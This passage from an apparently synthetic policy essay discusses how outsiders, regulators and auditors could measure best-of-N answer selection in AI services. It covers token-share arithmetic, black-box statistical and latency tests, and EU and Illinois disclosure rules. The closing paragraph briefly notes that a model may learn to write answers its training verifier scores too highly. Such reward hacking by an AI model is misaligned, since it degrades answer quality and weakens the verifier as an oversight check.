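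The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the drop is due to changes in the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, the team made several others stricter, and the list of companies changed. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A provider that published its selection share once might not keep doing so.

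Some companies may not know the figure. IBM and Writer told the index's team that they have no usage information from the businesses that run their models. The index can give points for such an answer if the company names who has the information, so a high score doesn't always mean a company has published a number. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own services and should know more, but they can't reliably tell when customers are choosing among candidate answers.

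Adding an indicator on selection would be an easy way to get some answers. Some companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft because the 2025 index covered it. Large developers such as Google and OpenAI scored in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that they want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for the top. Partnership on AI could also ask about selection in its annual review, which already examines how 13 providers share usage information (described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

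### A monthly routine for outsiders

Outsiders can already track the modes and panels that companies sell by name. On a fixed day each month, a researcher could download OpenRouter's token totals as the denominator, using the service described in *Daily token totals for top 50 models*. Pro models and Fusion are probably too small to have their own rows in that data, so the researcher would copy their token counts from their pages on OpenRouter's website.

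For a consistent series, the researcher has to add up variants of the same model, which OpenRouter counts separately. The researcher should also use the same 30 days for every model, because the monthly ranking covers the last 30 days. The download can be filtered by prompt length, tool use and subject. The first two filters apply to the exact counts, but OpenRouter bases the subject filter on a sample that it scales up, so the series should avoid that filter. OpenRouter allows anyone to republish its rankings with attribution, so the researcher can release the data along with the results.

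The researcher would then run a fixed set of prompts in standard and pro mode, as in the paired test described earlier. At that example's costs of $0.104 and $0.443 per request, running 50 prompts three times in each mode would cost about $82.

Since GPT-5.6, the tokens that OpenAI reports for a pro request should include the extra work. If pro mode has a share z of a model's total tokens, and m is the ratio of pro usage to standard usage on the same prompts, the extra work takes

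z × (m − 1) / m

of all the model's tokens. With z = 0.5% and m = 4.8, this is 0.40%.

Fifty prompts are enough for this purpose. Suppose the usage for a single prompt typically differs from its expected value by as much as the average usage. The 95% range for m would then be wide, about 3.5 to 6.1, but the extra work would still be between 0.36% and 0.42% of tokens. The uncertainty about how pro mode works matters far more, because OpenAI might use all of the extra tokens for selection or none of them. The researcher should therefore publish a range of 0 to 0.42%.

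New models would interrupt the series. When OpenAI replaces a model, the researcher should test the old and new versions in the same month to show how much of any change in m comes from the new version. The researcher should also keep some prompts private, in case a provider adjusts its service to perform well on the public ones.

This routine would take little effort and could show whether use of pro modes and ready-made panels is growing. But it would miss any selection that providers don't announce, as well as selection that customers run themselves, which the combined estimate depends on most.

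### Black-box tests

A researcher can look for unannounced selection by asking an API the same question many times and comparing the answers with those the model would give without selection.

For example, suppose a model answers a question "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time, and a verifier prefers "yes". The service will return "yes" whenever at least one candidate has that answer. With N candidates, the probability of this is

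1 − 0.7^N

or 51% for two candidates and 76% for four.

The researcher needs to know the original 30%, which an ordinary customer can't observe directly if the service always uses selection. Some APIs provide it by returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. If the API reports a probability of 30% for "yes" but returns it in 51% of replies, something other than ordinary sampling is probably affecting the answers.

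Providers and customers can also shift the answers by lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Lower temperatures favor whichever answer is already most likely, so in this example they would make "no" more common and couldn't explain a rise in "yes". Voting is harder to distinguish from a lower temperature because it also favors the most likely answer. If the service generated three candidates and took a vote, "no" would rise from 70% to 78%.

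With a known baseline, about 40 replies would usually be enough to detect best-of-2 if the service used it on every request. If the service used it on a random 1% of requests, the frequency of "yes" would rise only from 30% to 30.2%, and the researcher would need about 370,000 replies. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A service would probably reserve selection for difficult requests, so a test with simple questions might not detect it, regardless of the number of replies. The test would also fail if the verifier did not tend to score "yes" and "no" differently.

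Reasoning models make the test less useful. By the time such a model writes "yes", its hidden chain of thought has usually determined the answer, so the reported probability will be close to 100% whether the service generated one chain or picked the best of ten.

Another test measures how long the service takes to send the first word, because it must finish comparing any complete answers before it starts replying. The researcher could ask for answers of different lengths and see whether longer ones take longer to start. At 75 tokens a second, generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 13 seconds. If a model without hidden reasoning starts a reply of that length within a second, the service probably isn't comparing complete answers. A long wait is less informative, because the service might be running an output check on a single finished answer.

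Batching and caching can interfere with both tests. When a provider processes requests in batches, the wait depends partly on how heavily other customers are using the service, so the researcher would have to mix short and long requests over several days. If the provider reuses stored answers to repeated questions, 40 replies might contain only one independent answer. Adding a few random words to each question could prevent this but might change the model's probabilities.

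A provider could hide selection by delaying all its replies or by no longer returning log-probabilities. These tests are therefore better at detecting heavy selection by a provider that isn't hiding it than at showing that a provider uses no selection.

### Regulators and auditors

Regulators could avoid these problems by asking providers for their own records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a question about inference compute, but the question doesn't cover selection.

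The code's documentation form has a field for a "benchmarked" number of operations on a specified task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The figure would be the same whether the company's product generates one candidate per request or ten, because a footnote limits the item to information that depends only on the model, and the number of candidates depends on the service built around the model. The footnote also treats inference compute as part of the model's energy consumption, which the Act covers, so the drafters evidently didn't accept Microsoft's argument that the item was out of scope.

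Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this figure, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that sign the code also agree to provide "any additional information" that the AI Office needs for its tasks under the Act, so the Office could ask for the selection share if it could explain why it needed it.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers models with systemic risk, offers one possible justification. It states that companies' risk assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system around the model and the computing resources available at inference. Selection can affect these risks because a bad verifier can make unacceptable answers more common. But to assess that risk, the Office would need to know the number of candidates and how the verifier behaves, and the selection share wouldn't show either.

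Until recently, policymakers had little reason to ask about inference. Ord explains that major AI rules use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, with the EU's threshold set at 10^25 operations. He warns that such thresholds may become less useful as companies improve performance by using more compute at deployment. This strengthens the case for collecting data on inference, although selection would be only one part of that data.

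Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they publish. Those materials could include records from the systems that serve users, but only if the audit covers those systems.

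Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audits as checks on whether developers comply with the Act's framework requirements. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's topics, which include assessments of catastrophic risk, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal use of models. If a developer relied on a verifier to keep dangerous answers from users, an auditor might well examine that verifier, but would have much less reason to calculate how much compute the developer spends on choosing better essays. The public would also learn little from the audit, because developers have to publish only a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

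Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with access to serving logs could count candidate answers and verifier calls directly. If the companies let them examine only unreleased models, they would learn no more than other outsiders about how deployed products select answers.

### A minimal report

A provider could describe its use of selection in a short table. The entries below are for an invented provider and give exact figures for a regulator and ranges for the public.

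| Item | For a regulator | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Affected-request share, p | 0.9% | Under 1% |
| Median N for affected requests | 4 | 2–5 |
| 95th-percentile N | 64 | 50–100 |
| Type of verifier | Reward model, v = 0.02 | Reward model |
| Inference compute used for verification | 0.13% | Under 1% |
| Inference compute used for extra candidates | 5.6% | 5–20% |
| Verifier also used in training | Yes | Yes |

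The selection share is the sum of the two compute rows, or about 5.7%. The row for extra candidates is necessary because the median and 95th percentile don't determine the average number of candidates. Here, 6% of affected requests have 64 candidates and the rest have four, so the average is 7.6. If 45% had 64 candidates, the median and 95th percentile would stay the same, but the average would be 31 and the extra candidates would take about 21% of inference compute. (These calculations assume that affected requests would use an average amount of compute without selection.)

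The EU form already combines exact figures with ranges. The AI Office can request a model's parameter count to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get one of eight ranges. For training compute, the AI Office can request two significant figures and national authorities only the order of magnitude. Microsoft asked for ranges instead of exact numbers when it objected to reporting the size of training datasets, so companies might also accept ranges for reporting the compute used for selection.

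Even a wide range would be useful, since our estimate for the whole market runs from a few tenths of a percent to a little over a third. If a large provider reported that extra candidates took 5–20% of its inference compute, we could rule out both a negligible share and the highest values for that provider. Its rivals would learn very little about its margins or how its verifier works.

A company that considered even this too revealing could give its figures to an industry body or regulator, which would publish one range for several companies. At least three would have to take part, because with only two, either company could use its own figures to narrow down the other's. None should be so large that the total mostly reflects its own figure. But people who use a particular product couldn't learn how much selection it involves.

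Companies might also change their services to report less selection. A provider could merge its candidates into a new answer instead of picking one, or have the model write several solutions within a single chain of thought. Neither counts as selection under the definition used here. The report should therefore list synthesis separately and use definitions set before companies collect their data. Companies could still report less selection by moving the work into long chains of thought.

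An auditor could check the share of requests that involve selection by choosing requests at random and counting the model calls behind each one. If the true share were 0.9%, a sample of 10,000 requests would include about 90 that involve selection, and the auditor could estimate the share to within about 0.2 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would include only about nine. To check the compute figures, the auditor should sample requests that use more compute more heavily, because a few requests with 64 candidates can account for much of the total compute.

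The last row of the table is worth publishing even when every other entry is small, because a verifier used in training affects every answer the model gives. The model may also have learned to write answers that the verifier scores too highly. The verifier would then be less likely to catch the mistakes in those answers when it chooses among candidates.
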